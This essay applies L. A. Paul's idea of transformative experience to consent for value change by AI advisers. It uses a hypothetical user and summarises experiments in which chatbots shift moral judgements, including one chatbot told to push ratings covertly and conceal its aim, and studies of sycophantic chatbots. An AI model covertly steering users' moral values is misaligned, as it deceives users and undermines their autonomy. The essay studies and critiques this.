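# Transformative experience and consent to having one's values changed by AI

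## What is a transformative experience, and what does consent do?

In a transformative experience, a person learns something they could learn only by going through it, and what they care about most changes. Philosophers have applied the idea to parenthood, religious conversion, serious illness and some psychiatric treatments. People ordinarily use consent to permit others to do things that would otherwise wrong them. Consent is difficult to apply to a transformative experience because the person agreeing to it cannot yet picture it, and may later judge the result by standards they do not yet hold. AI systems that give moral advice raise the same difficulty.

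In an imagined case, Karin believes that a person's first duty is to family. She pays part of her father's rent, and she thinks there is something wrong with people who send money to strangers while their relatives go short. She subscribes to an AI adviser, a chatbot sold for talking over personal decisions, and tells it she wants help to become a morally better person. She uses it most evenings for a year, and no single conversation stands out afterwards. By the end of the year she believes that a stranger's need counts for as much as a relative's, gives a fifth of her income to a malaria charity, and has told her father that the rent money will stop. She now sees her old loyalty as favouritism, though a year earlier she would have called her new attitude cold. The adviser gave her no false information, and she is glad of the change.

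Whether her invitation made the change acceptable depends on what kind of change she went through and how much an invitation can permit. By her present standards, she asked to become better and did, but by her earlier standards, she asked for help and lost something she would have fought to keep.

### The durian, the vampire and the first child

In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk on the website Edge, the Yale philosopher L. A. Paul describes a traveller in Thailand choosing between two fruits for breakfast. One is ripe pineapple, which the traveller knows and likes, and the other is ripe durian, a Southeast Asian fruit the traveller has never eaten. Descriptions of durian are little help. Some people compare the taste to vanilla ice cream eaten beside a sewer, others call durian the king of fruits, and trained chefs disagree as widely as anyone. The traveller can find out what durian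 is like only by tasting it. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, meaning that it teaches a person what something is like when nothing else could. She compares it with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary has grown up in a black-and-white room and could have read everything ever written about colour, yet learns what red looks like when she first sees a red fire engine.

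Very little hangs on breakfast. The traveller can toss a coin, and will leave the table with the same loyalties and ambitions as before.

In Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, the reader has one chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently, with immortal strength, new senses and a diet of animal blood. All the reader's friends have already accepted. They say that they love it, that it gives them a sense of purpose they never had as humans, and that no human could understand it. The new senses make the change epistemically transformative. It is also personally transformative, which means that it changes a person's core preferences, values or sense of who they are. The friends' enthusiasm is therefore hard to use in making the decision, because it expresses the preferences of vampires and the person deciding is still human.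 Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are transformative in both ways.

The vampire example represents choices that people really face, and Paul's main case is having a first child. Prospective parents can learn a lot about the tiredness and expense, but on Paul's account they cannot know what their attachment to the child will be like, because that depends on the particular child, who does not exist yet. Becoming a parent also often changes what they care about. Paul argues that in such cases people cannot choose rationally in the way they naturally want to, by comparing what each future would be like to live.

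Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little a person can know about such an experience beforehand. Elizabeth Harman, whose objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, points out that a person who has half-raised a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Paul replies that such a person may have had the transformative experience already. A drawback of this reply is that nobody can classify an experience as transformative or ordinary without asking who is having it. Villiger (2024), in a review of the debate also titled *Transformative Experience*, adds that it remains unclear at what point an experience becomes transformative. Karin had never lost one moral outlook and built another, but a woman who had might have found Karin's year familiar.

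### Values, beliefs and passing wants

Values are the relatively stable standards by which a person judges what matters. A change of values differs from a change of factual belief and from a passing want. In March, Karin learned that a charity she supported spent most of its income on fundraising, and she moved her donation elsewhere. Her factual beliefs had changed, but she still applied the same standard, that help should reach the people it is meant for. In June she saw film of a flood and wanted to give away a month's pay, a passing want that had gone by the weekend. By autumn she had come to judge that her father had no stronger claim on her money than a stranger did. This was a change of values, and it altered how she spent her bonus, what she argued about with her brother and what she felt ashamed of.

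The boundaries between these kinds of change are not sharp, because a new belief can also change how someone lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Saul, whose conversion on the road to Damascus changed both what he believed and how he lived. Still, a change of moral outlook is a strong candidate for personal transformation. The same entry reports psychological studies in which people treated moral traits and personality as the features most central to who someone is.

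Whether Karin's year was also epistemically transformative is less obvious, since impartial concern has no sensory quality like a taste or a colour. But she had known the number of malaria deaths for years without being troubled by it. Villiger quotes the philosopher David Sobel's remark that people can be vividly aware of facts and still not appreciate their significance until an experience makes them feel it. If this happened to Karin, she learned something during the year that a briefing in January could not have taught her.

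Paul's best-known examples of transformative experience are abrupt, but Carel and Kidd (2020), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformations unfold over long periods. In a cumulative transformative experience, many small episodes produce a transformation that none of them would produce alone. Love often works like this. A first coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance transforms nobody, yet after twenty years the person has different preferences and plans. How sudden such changes usually are is an open empirical question, according to the entry on transformative experience in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Slow transformations are awkward for consent because there is no obvious moment at which to ask for it.

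Carel and Kidd also distinguish transformations that people choose from those that result from an action people chose without considering how it might transform them. In Villiger's summary, the example is a woman who pulls a child out of the path of a car, is hit herself, and lives with a disability from then on. Karin chose the conversations, but whether she also chose the transformation depends on what she had in mind when she typed her request.

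None of these examples involves an AI adviser. In August 2021, Paul discussed the vampire question in relation to social media in an interview with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin for the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021). The published takeaways include the question of what meaningful informed consent could be when a technology changes the preferences people would use to decide whether to adopt it.

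### What valid consent changes

*Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) illustrates the effect and limits of consent with a traveller who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. By agreeing, the friend temporarily waives the right that the traveller not take the car. Taking it then no longer wrongs the friend in the way that taking it without permission would have. It might still be wrong all things considered, for instance if the trip is unimportant and the friend's family badly needs the car that week.

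Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, define valid consent as consent that successfully waives a person's right against an act. The waiver applies only to a particular act by a particular person. A patient who lets a doctor draw blood has not given anyone else permission to draw it, or given the doctor permission to hug them.

This limits what Karin's invitation could achieve. If her consent was valid, she cannot complain that the company changed her values without permission. But her consent does not answer her father's complaint about the rent or settle whether her new values are any good.

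Another question is whether Karin had a right to waive in the first place. A friend who argues with her over dinner needs no permission, even if the argument changes her mind. Consent matters here only if a year of conversation with a commercial adviser interferes with her in a way that the friend does not. Medical ethics offers a rough guide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the case for demanding robust consent is stronger when an intervention has a large effect on a life, when it touches disputed questions of value, and when the practitioner has conflicting interests and little supervision. The entry concerns patients and research volunteers, so applying it to AI advisers extends its scope, but all of those conditions plausibly hold for a product that reshapes moral views and earns its maker a subscription fee.

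### The components, and the one under threat

Medical ethicists usually divide valid consent into five components: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself (Faden and Beauchamp 1986, *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*).

Karin is competent to consent, since she is a healthy adult who runs her own affairs. According to Bromwich and Millum, in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, a competent person can waive claims against interference, while others may make certain decisions for a person who is not competent. Karin also acted voluntarily, because nobody threatened her or offered her anything that clouded her judgement.

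For Faden and Beauchamp, consenting requires more than going along with a proposal. A child who submits to a punishment at school has not authorized it. A person who authorizes something uses their own authority to give someone else the right to proceed, and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. Karin wrote her request unprompted, which looks like authorization. The box she ticked under the company's terms of service is weaker evidence of authorization. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish autonomous authorization from consent that satisfies an institution's rules, and either can occur without the other. They describe a nineteen-year-old who, after careful thought, agrees to give her injured twin a kidney in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorized the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, a ticked box can satisfy the rules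 when the person has authorized nothing.

The duty of disclosure requires whoever seeks consent to supply the relevant facts. Faden and Beauchamp argue that consent depends on understanding, which does not always require disclosure. A physician undergoing a familiar procedure, for example, can understand it without a briefing.

Transformative experience threatens understanding. The company could have warned Karin that long use might greatly change her moral views, and she would have understood the warning. But she could not have known what it would be like to consider her father's rent and feel no special pull to help with it, or how she would then weigh his disappointment. A longer warning would have helped little, just as a longer description of durian does little to convey its taste. Philosophers dispute whether this kind of ignorance invalidates consent. Millum and Bromwich hold that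 a man can validly consent to sex for the first time without knowing what it will be like.

Karin's request also has a more ordinary weakness. People consent to an act under some description, and the parties can have different descriptions in mind. Millum and Bromwich imagine a patient who agrees to "a needle" for a muscle biopsy. If he thinks this means an ordinary hypodermic and the doctor means a much wider gun needle, communication has failed and he has consented to neither. "Help me become a morally better person" can be misunderstood in the same way. Karin may have meant that she wanted to live up to the standards she already had, for example by being more patient with her father or more honest at work. The adviser's conversations put the standards themselves in question. If she meant only the former, she never agreed to that, however well she could have imagined the result.

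### Three ways of giving permission ahead of time

A more careful Karin could have put her permission in a more deliberate form than one typed sentence.

She could have given advance consent, agreeing before the first conversation to a year of moral discussion and accepting that her values might change. That consent would rest entirely on the judgement of her earlier self, who had seen none of the outcome.

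A Ulysses contract is named after Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and ordered them to ignore his pleas for release. Karin would have made one if, in January, she had told the adviser to hold her to her family duties even if she later asked it to stop.

With a standing authorization, she would have told the adviser to challenge her moral views whenever the occasion arose, without approving each challenge. The closest medical parallel is general consent to whatever the physician considers appropriate, which bioethicists usually disapprove of, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

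## Do conversations with AI change what people value?

Karin's year is hypothetical, and no study has yet followed real people through one like it. In shorter experiments, people judge a moral question, discuss it with a chatbot and judge it again, and their judgements usually shift. It is harder to establish whether their values change too, and the question of consent arises only if they do.

### Five minutes with a persuading chatbot

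*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Hong Kong in which 53 young adults read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job poorly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and rated the same act again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts a third time.

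For four of the eight acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to move the participant's rating. If the rating started above 5, the chatbot pressed for leniency by bringing up the wrongdoer's motives, the pressures of the situation and the chance of undoing the harm. If it started below 5, the chatbot pressed for strictness by bringing up foreseeable harm, the duties of a role and people the participant had overlooked. If it started at exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. The chatbot was instructed to use questions and comparisons and never reveal which way it was pushing. For the other four acts, a second chatbot made small talk, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

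| Chatbot's aim | Participants | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rating | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient rating | the same 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| More lenient rating | all 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk | all 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The figures for strictness come from only 26 people because the other 21 had rated none of their four acts below 5. Both shifts were statistically significant immediately and at follow-up, while the small-talk ratings did not change significantly. The paper's abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not significant for either shift, so it is safer to say the ratings held steady. The chatbot had only a weak effect on punishment ratings. They did not fall significantly when it urged leniency, and when it urged strictness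 they rose significantly only at follow-up.

### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot tried to move high ratings down and low ratings up, towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way even without a chatbot, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gives the manager an 8 on an irritable afternoon will often give her a 7 the next time.

Comparing the averages with those for small talk does not remove the problem. The small-talk ratings started near the middle on average, so if the high ones fell while the low ones rose, their average would hardly change. The study's overall persuasion index has the same weakness. For the persuaded acts, it divides the movement in the chatbot's direction by the first rating, so a fall from 8 to 7 counts as +1/8 and a rise from 2 to 3 counts as +1/2. For the small-talk acts, it divides the plain change by the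 first rating, so the same rise still counts as +1/2 but the fall counts as −1/8. Drift towards the middle therefore adds up for the persuaded acts but partly cancels out for the small-talk acts.

In their supplement, Teng and colleagues split the small-talk acts into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Their result holds up well over the five minutes of conversation. Ratings moved after persuasion but not for small-talk acts that started on the same side of the scale (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness).

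The experiment gives good evidence that a chatbot can change a moral rating immediately, but weaker evidence that the change lasts two weeks. In the small-talk group, ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly between the second rating and the follow-up, although nobody had argued for leniency. The persuaded ratings stayed roughly the same over that period. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion lasted independently of regression, but it also means that the unpersuaded ratings were moving closer to the persuaded ones. Showing a lasting effect would require comparing the two groups' total change from first rating to follow-up, but the supplement compares the first rating with the second and the second with the follow-up. For strictness, the later comparison was not significant (p = 0.120).

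The measured effect also depends on the choice of small talk as the comparison. In the essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect can only be defined relative to what people would have done otherwise. Five minutes discussing the manager with a friend, or thinking about her alone, might have shifted the ratings too. Because the comparison was a chat about pets, the effect attributed to the chatbot includes any change that a second look at the case would have produced.

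Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the two chatbots about equally likable and equally convincing. But participants could have given those ratings and still known that a chatbot was trying to influence them. The chatbot's instructions did require it to conceal the attempt. Participants signed consent forms after hearing that the session consisted of eight rounds of interaction and a questionnaire, and the persuasion took place during those interactions.

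### A fairer test of persistence

When people are randomly assigned to chatbots that push in opposite directions, any drift towards the middle should affect both groups alike. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts break moral rules whatever good they do. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged twenty dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all twenty with a randomly assigned chatbot, judging each one after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone again.

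In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act breaks a moral rule but leads to a good outcome. In the other ten, the act achieves too little to justify the harm, so it is wrong under both utilitarianism and deontology. The utilitarian score is the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the second set minus the share they reject in the first, and it measures how much an act's benefits affect their judgment. The deontological score is the share they reject in the first set divided by one minus the utilitarian score. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts in the second set and five of the ten in the first scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for utilitarianism and 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, for deontology. A person can score high on both measures.

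Each chatbot raised participants' scores for its own theory and left their scores for the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, so more than half of each remained. This is better evidence of persistence than the Hong Kong study offers. However, participants judged the same twenty dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered their earlier conclusions.

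*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 130 people in Japan. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves five, and ChatGPT then argued against whatever answer each had given. About 32 percent reversed their judgement when the killing meant pulling a switch, and 37 percent when it meant pushing a man off a footbridge. Some of these reversals may again be ordinary wavering, since any change of mind would have matched ChatGPT's argument, and people who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to switch. General trust in AI did not predict reversal. In the footbridge case, older adults with lower cognitive functioning were especially likely to reverse their judgement.

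### Is a rating a value?

Teng and colleagues put "moral values" in their title, but their participants rated particular acts, and a rating can change while the standard behind it stays the same. The chatbot argued for leniency by citing motives, pressures and whether the harm was reversible. A participant who came to believe the manager had acted under pressure from the owner could lower their rating while disapproving of favouritism as much as before. Karin's judgement also changed without a change in her standards when she moved her donation away from the wasteful charity in March.

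If a chatbot changes someone's standards, their judgments should also change in cases it never discussed. The second study by Lyu and colleagues offers some evidence of this. They assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to judging the dilemmas alone, then asked about eleven imaginary policy proposals that neither chatbot had argued for or against, including ones on abortion rights, mandatory vaccination and restrictions on gun ownership. The rule-based chatbot raised deontological scores, which in turn lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all eleven. The utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect.

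This is closer to a change of values than a revised opinion of one manager would be. But the link depends on a statistical association between people's scores and their policy views, which the researchers measured in the same sitting. An hour of arguments about breaking moral rules might make people temporarily wary of approving anything new. An effect on policy views that lasted two weeks would be stronger evidence of a change in values.

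Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They gave 200 American adults a standard questionnaire about the importance of goals such as achievement, security and concern for others. In each of three rounds, participants read a new dilemma from a real person, wrote advice and filled in the questionnaire. Before writing advice in the second round, some talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

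Even so, the people who had chatted shifted towards personal goals and away from social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers. Most of the shift came from values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference had nearly disappeared. Rahman and colleagues explain that a person's underlying ranking of values usually changes over years, while the priorities active in a given judgement respond to the situation. On that account, the chatbots changed which values came to mind but not the underlying ranking.

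AI's effects on verdicts may have outlasted its effects on values because the chatbots that produced the two-week effects were trying to persuade, while those in the questionnaire study were instructed not to. Values can respond to deliberate pressure. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to shift values, which found small to medium effects, and mention one half-hour intervention whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. In an experiment closer to Karin's case, a chatbot would press one moral outlook for months, and researchers would measure participants' values long after the last conversation.

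### What Claude's users ask it to judge

In experiments, researchers choose what people talk about. To study ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Language models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect users' privacy. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on scales from none to severe.

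One scale measures what the researchers call value judgment distortion potential, where users hand moral judgments over to the AI, whose values could then displace their own. In a mild case, a user asks once whether it was wrong to disappear after three dates, and the AI answers with a flat yes. In a severe case, a user asks more than forty times in one conversation whether they are a good person. Helping a user clarify what they already care about, or setting out several perspectives, does not count.

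Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. At a hundred million conversations a day, the illustrative volume that Sharma and colleagues use, that would be between ten thousand and a hundred thousand severe cases a day. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed it. The verdicts were mostly about other people in the user's life, especially partners. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general.

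All of this concerns potential effects, not actual ones. The researchers counted someone as actually affected only if the transcript showed that the user had taken on a value from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. They excluded genuine moral learning, in which a user reflects on the AI's perspective, changes position and feels that the new view is their own. They found no cases that met these criteria. By comparison, signs that users had come to believe something false appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own judgement appeared in 0.018 percent.

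The count of zero is weak evidence about how often values change, because a user would have to adopt the value, regret it and tell the chatbot so, all within one conversation. The researchers could not find a positive example on which to test this part of their method, and they warn against reading the result as evidence of absence. Regret is a poor way to detect that someone's values have changed, whatever it may show about whether the change was acceptable. Karin, for example, would not be counted even if all her conversations were in the sample, because no single evening changed her much and she is glad of the result, which looks like moral learning on these criteria.

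### Could small changes add up to a transformation?

None of these studies recorded a transformative experience in Paul's sense. A half-point shift on a nine-point scale does not change a person's core preferences, so it is not personally transformative. A five-minute chat is not epistemically transformative either, because someone could learn nearly everything the participant learned by reading the transcript.

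A long relationship with an adviser is a better candidate, because it could be what Carel and Kidd call a cumulative transformative experience. They did not have chatbots in mind, and their idea extends to AI only if the effects of separate conversations accumulate. Suppose each evening's conversation moves Karin's outlook by an amount *s*, always in the same direction, and a share *r* of the total shift remains when the next one begins. After many evenings, the total levels off at *s* / (1 − *r*). If none of the shift remains, a year of conversations changes her outlook no more than one evening does. If 90 percent remains, the total shift is ten times as large, and at 99 percent it approaches a hundred times.

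Very small differences in how much of an effect persists therefore matter more than the size of the effect. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had mostly disappeared by the next task, which would put *r* close to zero. Lyu and colleagues found an effect that faded much more slowly, but it followed a single intensive session. The arithmetic also assumes that the hundredth conversation has as much influence as the first, which is doubtful because arguments become less persuasive with repetition.

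The pushes also need to keep the same direction. The Hong Kong chatbot's would not, because its rule would make it argue the other way once it had talked someone below 5. An adviser with a steady moral outlook could keep pushing the same way. But many commercial chatbots tend to agree with the user, and an adviser that agreed with Karin would have strengthened her loyalty to her father. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try a chatbot designed to agree with them, a neutral one and one that challenged them. Afterwards, 54.6 percent most wanted to carry on with the one designed to agree.

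The same researchers ran one of the few longer experiments. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The study did not measure moral values. People with the agreeable chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Compared with the neutral group, they became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI relative to friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The change in where they wanted to seek advice appeared early and persisted. Their intellectual humility did not differ from that of the neutral group.

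Another three-week study, *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), tracked what people used a chatbot for. Participants with a challenging chatbot increasingly used it to evaluate things by some norm. A direct comparison showed no difference in overall trends between the challenging, balanced and agreeable versions, so the challenging style may not be the cause. If the pattern is real, it suggests that within weeks people can get into the habit of asking an AI for moral verdicts, before any of their values have changed.

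So it is plausible, though unproven, that a year with an AI adviser could change someone's core values. It is harder to test whether the year would also teach them something they could learn only by living through it, as Karin's year may have done, and questionnaires about managers and trolleys would not detect this.

### No evening on which to ask

A surgeon can ask for consent because the patient can decide before the operation begins. A person choosing whether to become a vampire can also make the decision beforehand, even if they are poorly equipped to make it. Karin's year had no comparable point at which to ask for consent.

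On the first evening, she had no transformation to consider. The adviser asked whether she would still pay the rent if her father were a neighbour, and she found the question interesting. If the company had asked her permission for that conversation, she would have given it without a thought, and the same is true of every later evening. But agreeing to each of two hundred conversations is different from agreeing to their combined effect. A man can likewise accept every drink of an evening without having agreed to get drunk, and unlike her, he knows what the drinks can do to him.

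Asking later has a different problem. By June, Karin already thought that strangers had some claim on the money she gave her father. If the company had asked then whether she wanted to go on, she would have answered partly by the standards the conversations had given her. In December she could only have approved a change that had already happened. She never saw clearly where she was heading while she still held her January values.

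Perhaps nobody noticed the change while it was happening. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose priorities had shifted, so a user's impression of the adviser is a poor way to detect a change. The company might not notice either, particularly if it examined conversations one at a time, as Sharma and colleagues did. Friends and relatives are better placed to notice. Karin's brother, who argued with her about money all year, probably saw the change before she did. But friends and relatives become less likely to notice if people take their problems to an AI adviser instead of to them.

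A gradual process can still have checkpoints. People mature gradually, for example, but the law sets an age of adulthood, and this works well enough. A company could ask users for permission at sign-up or every few months, though whether repeated consent would solve the problem depends on what a general permission can cover. It could also give users a values questionnaire in January and again in June and show them how their answers changed. But according to research that Rahman and colleagues cite, asking people to reflect on their values can itself shift the priorities they report. The checkpoint dates would also be arbitrary from Karin's point of view, and some of the change would already have happened by the time a checkpoint showed her a difference.

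## Can it be rational to choose a change in one's own values?

Suppose the company had asked for Karin's consent anyway. In January, before her first conversation with the adviser, it warned her that a year of using it might change what she thought she owed her family. Her yes could be valid even if it was unwise, because people often validly consent to unwise things. But if nobody in her position could have a good reason to say yes, it would be hard to see her answer as a decision at all. Paul thinks the method people ordinarily use for big decisions doesn't work for choices like this. Some of Paul's critics think it does work, and others think people have a better method.

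### Paul's argument in steps

Paul's argument, which Villiger sets out in detail, runs roughly as follows.

1. A person chooses rationally by estimating how much each possible outcome would be worth to them, multiplying that by its probability, adding up the results for each option and taking the option with the highest total.
2. In choices that shape a life, much of an outcome's worth depends on what it would be like to live it. Paul calls this part of its worth subjective value.
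3. People assess the subjective value of a future by imagining themselves in it, and nobody can do this for a kind of experience they have never had.
4. The experience may also change the preferences a person uses for the weighing. They cannot predict the new preferences, and it is unclear whether they should decide by the old ones or the new ones.
5. So people cannot make these choices rationally in the ordinary way.

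Suppose Karin puts the chance that the year will change her outlook at 60 percent and scores her present life at 50 out of 100. If she scores the changed life at 10, as her January values suggest, the year is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26, and she should refuse. If she scores it at 90, as she would in December, the year is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, and she should accept. Knowing the probabilities does not help her, because she does not know which score to use.

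Subjective value covers more than pleasure. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes a man blind from birth who is considering an operation to give him sight. He gets around well, but the skills he built over a lifetime of blindness would not carry over, and his relationships would change too. He wants to know what a sighted life would be like to judge whether it is worth those losses. Paul limits her argument to personal choices like his, which impersonal reasons do not settle. McQueen, in *Choosing to be changed*, repeats Elizabeth Barnes's example of a queen whose country needs an heir. The queen can reasonably decide to have a child without imagining motherhood.

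### Is this just a gamble?

Some critics reject step 1. As Villiger reports, Isaacs and Khan point out that in standard decision theory people choose by their current preferences and need not look inward to find out how much they value each outcome. On this view, a transformative choice is an ordinary gamble with a great deal of uncertainty. Under a theory economists commonly use, choosing to have a child is rational so long as the parent's preferences are consistent.

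This reply refutes the view that such choices can never be rational in any sense. It helps an undecided person less, because many different rankings of the options are consistent, and Paul is concerned with how people reason their way to a choice. Deciding by current preferences also tends to favour staying the same. In January, Karin strongly preferred to look after her father, and unless she wished just as strongly to correct her moral views, her preferences would have counted against the year.

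Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such decisions before Paul did, accepts that people cannot make them rationally and suggests making them reasonably instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a couple who move in together before marrying, which makes the change smaller and lets them back out. Karin's year had both advantages, since she took it one evening at a time and could cancel whenever she liked, but the small steps were also why she never noticed how much she had changed.

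### Asking people who have been through it

Many of Paul's critics reject step 3. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. A person who knows this can rationally look inside with no idea what they will see. Similarly, surveys of parents could supply the values that a prospective parent cannot imagine. Richard Pettigrew would extend this method to step 4 by using statistics on how people's preferences change, then weighing the preferences of earlier and later selves together.

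Other critics think people can imagine more than Paul allows. Amy Kind suggests that someone can start by imagining an evening of babysitting and build up to imagining parenthood. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. Both kinds of prediction may still be poor, but if so, the problem is not specific to transformative experiences.

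Paul agrees that people should listen to good evidence about what would make them happy, but she denies that it settles the choice. If she told a blind man that green would be his favourite colour, he still would not know what seeing green is like. She also points out that people who have had a frontal lobotomy seem very content, but that their contentment is not a reason to have one. If an experience makes people glad they had it, their gladness is not an independent test of whether it was right for them.

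The lobotomy example shows that later contentment is not enough, but not that it is worthless as evidence. People discount a lobotomy patient's contentment because the operation damaged the patient's capacity to judge, and nobody thinks that having a child does the same. If the company told Karin that nine in ten users were glad of their year, she would need to know whether the year had left their judgement intact, which a satisfaction score cannot establish. She would learn more from facts she could assess by her January standards, such as how many users had stopped supporting a relative.

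She would also need to know whether the figure applied to her. In an example from Sarah Moss, half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who may decline one cannot apply the overall figure to herself. Users with a dependent parent could differ from other users in the same way.

Paul's deeper objection is that a choice about what kind of person to become should be the chooser's own, and a person who simply follows the statistics lets someone else make it. Bailey calls this the authenticity problem in *What must be lost* (*Synthese*, 2023). On her reading of Paul, people want such choices to make complete sense from their own perspective, which requires them to understand first-hand both what they are choosing and what they care about.

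Paul does allow a person to authentically refuse an experience on scientific evidence alone if that evidence shows very clearly that it will go badly, as with heroin. Villiger goes further, arguing that a person can choose authentically by combining testimony with reflection on their own past and present desires. This seems right for ordinary advice, since a woman who questions ten parents and decides for herself how much their answers count is still making her own decision. Paul's worry is more serious when the company that would change Karin also selects the testimony.

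### Choosing in order to find out

Paul argues that people can rationally choose a transformation for the sake of revelation. They cannot know what parenthood will be like, but they can know whether they want to find out, and to discover who they will become, whether that turns out well or badly. Refusing can be just as rational. In Paul's view, people who do not want children are not necessarily mistaken about what is best for them. They may prefer to remain who they are, even if they would be happier as parents.

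According to Villiger, few philosophers accepted this. If an unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything a person knows, it could outweigh the value of discovery too. Curiosity also can't help someone choose between two transformations, since both would reveal something. Callard (2017) similarly argues in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* that the wish for discovery would be a reason both to have a child and to emigrate, so it cannot explain why someone chooses one in particular.

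Paul was writing about children and careers, and her 2019 reply mentions AI only as an example of a technology whose consequences nobody can foresee. Her answer looks weaker for an adviser that someone else designed. Someone who joined the experiment by Lyu and colleagues to discover who they would become would have had the same reason to accept the rule-based chatbot as the utilitarian one, even though the researchers had chosen which way each would push people.

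Other people influence parents too, but nobody designs a child to give its parents a particular moral outlook. A user of a persuasive adviser may mainly discover which outlook its developer chose. The user still discovers what it is like to hold that outlook, but curiosity is a poor reason to let a company choose the direction of the change when the company could disclose it. If Karin had known that the adviser would argue for impartial concern, she could have accepted or refused that aim instead of relying on curiosity alone.

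### Deciding by who one already is

McQueen distinguishes two readings of Paul. On the strong reading, revelation is the only rational ground for choosing a transformation. On the weak reading, which is Paul's view, it is the only ground available to someone who wants to decide based on what the experience will be like. McQueen accepts the weak version but thinks people should often decide based on their practical identity, meaning the values, roles and commitments they endorse as their own.

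McQueen's example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She cannot know what the work will be like or how it will change her, but she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and that gives her good reason to go. She does not need to compare how going and staying would feel, just as someone who misses a football match to comfort a bereaved friend does not need to ask which evening would feel better. Julia might object that the work may change her values, but McQueen asks why that should matter if she wants her actions now to express what she cares about now.

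This is an objection to step 2, and other philosophers have raised similar ones. Bykvist and Stefánsson use the term "texture fetishist" for someone who judges outcomes largely by how they feel. Paul replies that when people must give up one kind of life for another, wanting to know what they will lose is part of choosing responsibly. That defence is fair in the blind man's case but less convincing for a change of moral outlook. Karin asked to become a better person, and how impartial concern feels has little bearing on whether it is better. Paul agrees that moral values matter in such choices but thinks they seldom settle the matter. For Karin, step 4 is the main problem, because she would have to judge which outlook is better by standards that the year might change.

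McQueen also thinks that curiosity is often the wrong reason to give other people. A woman who had a child only to find out what motherhood was like would have no acceptable answer if the child asked why she had become a mother. Karin's father would have a similar complaint if he lost his rent because his daughter was curious about who she might become.

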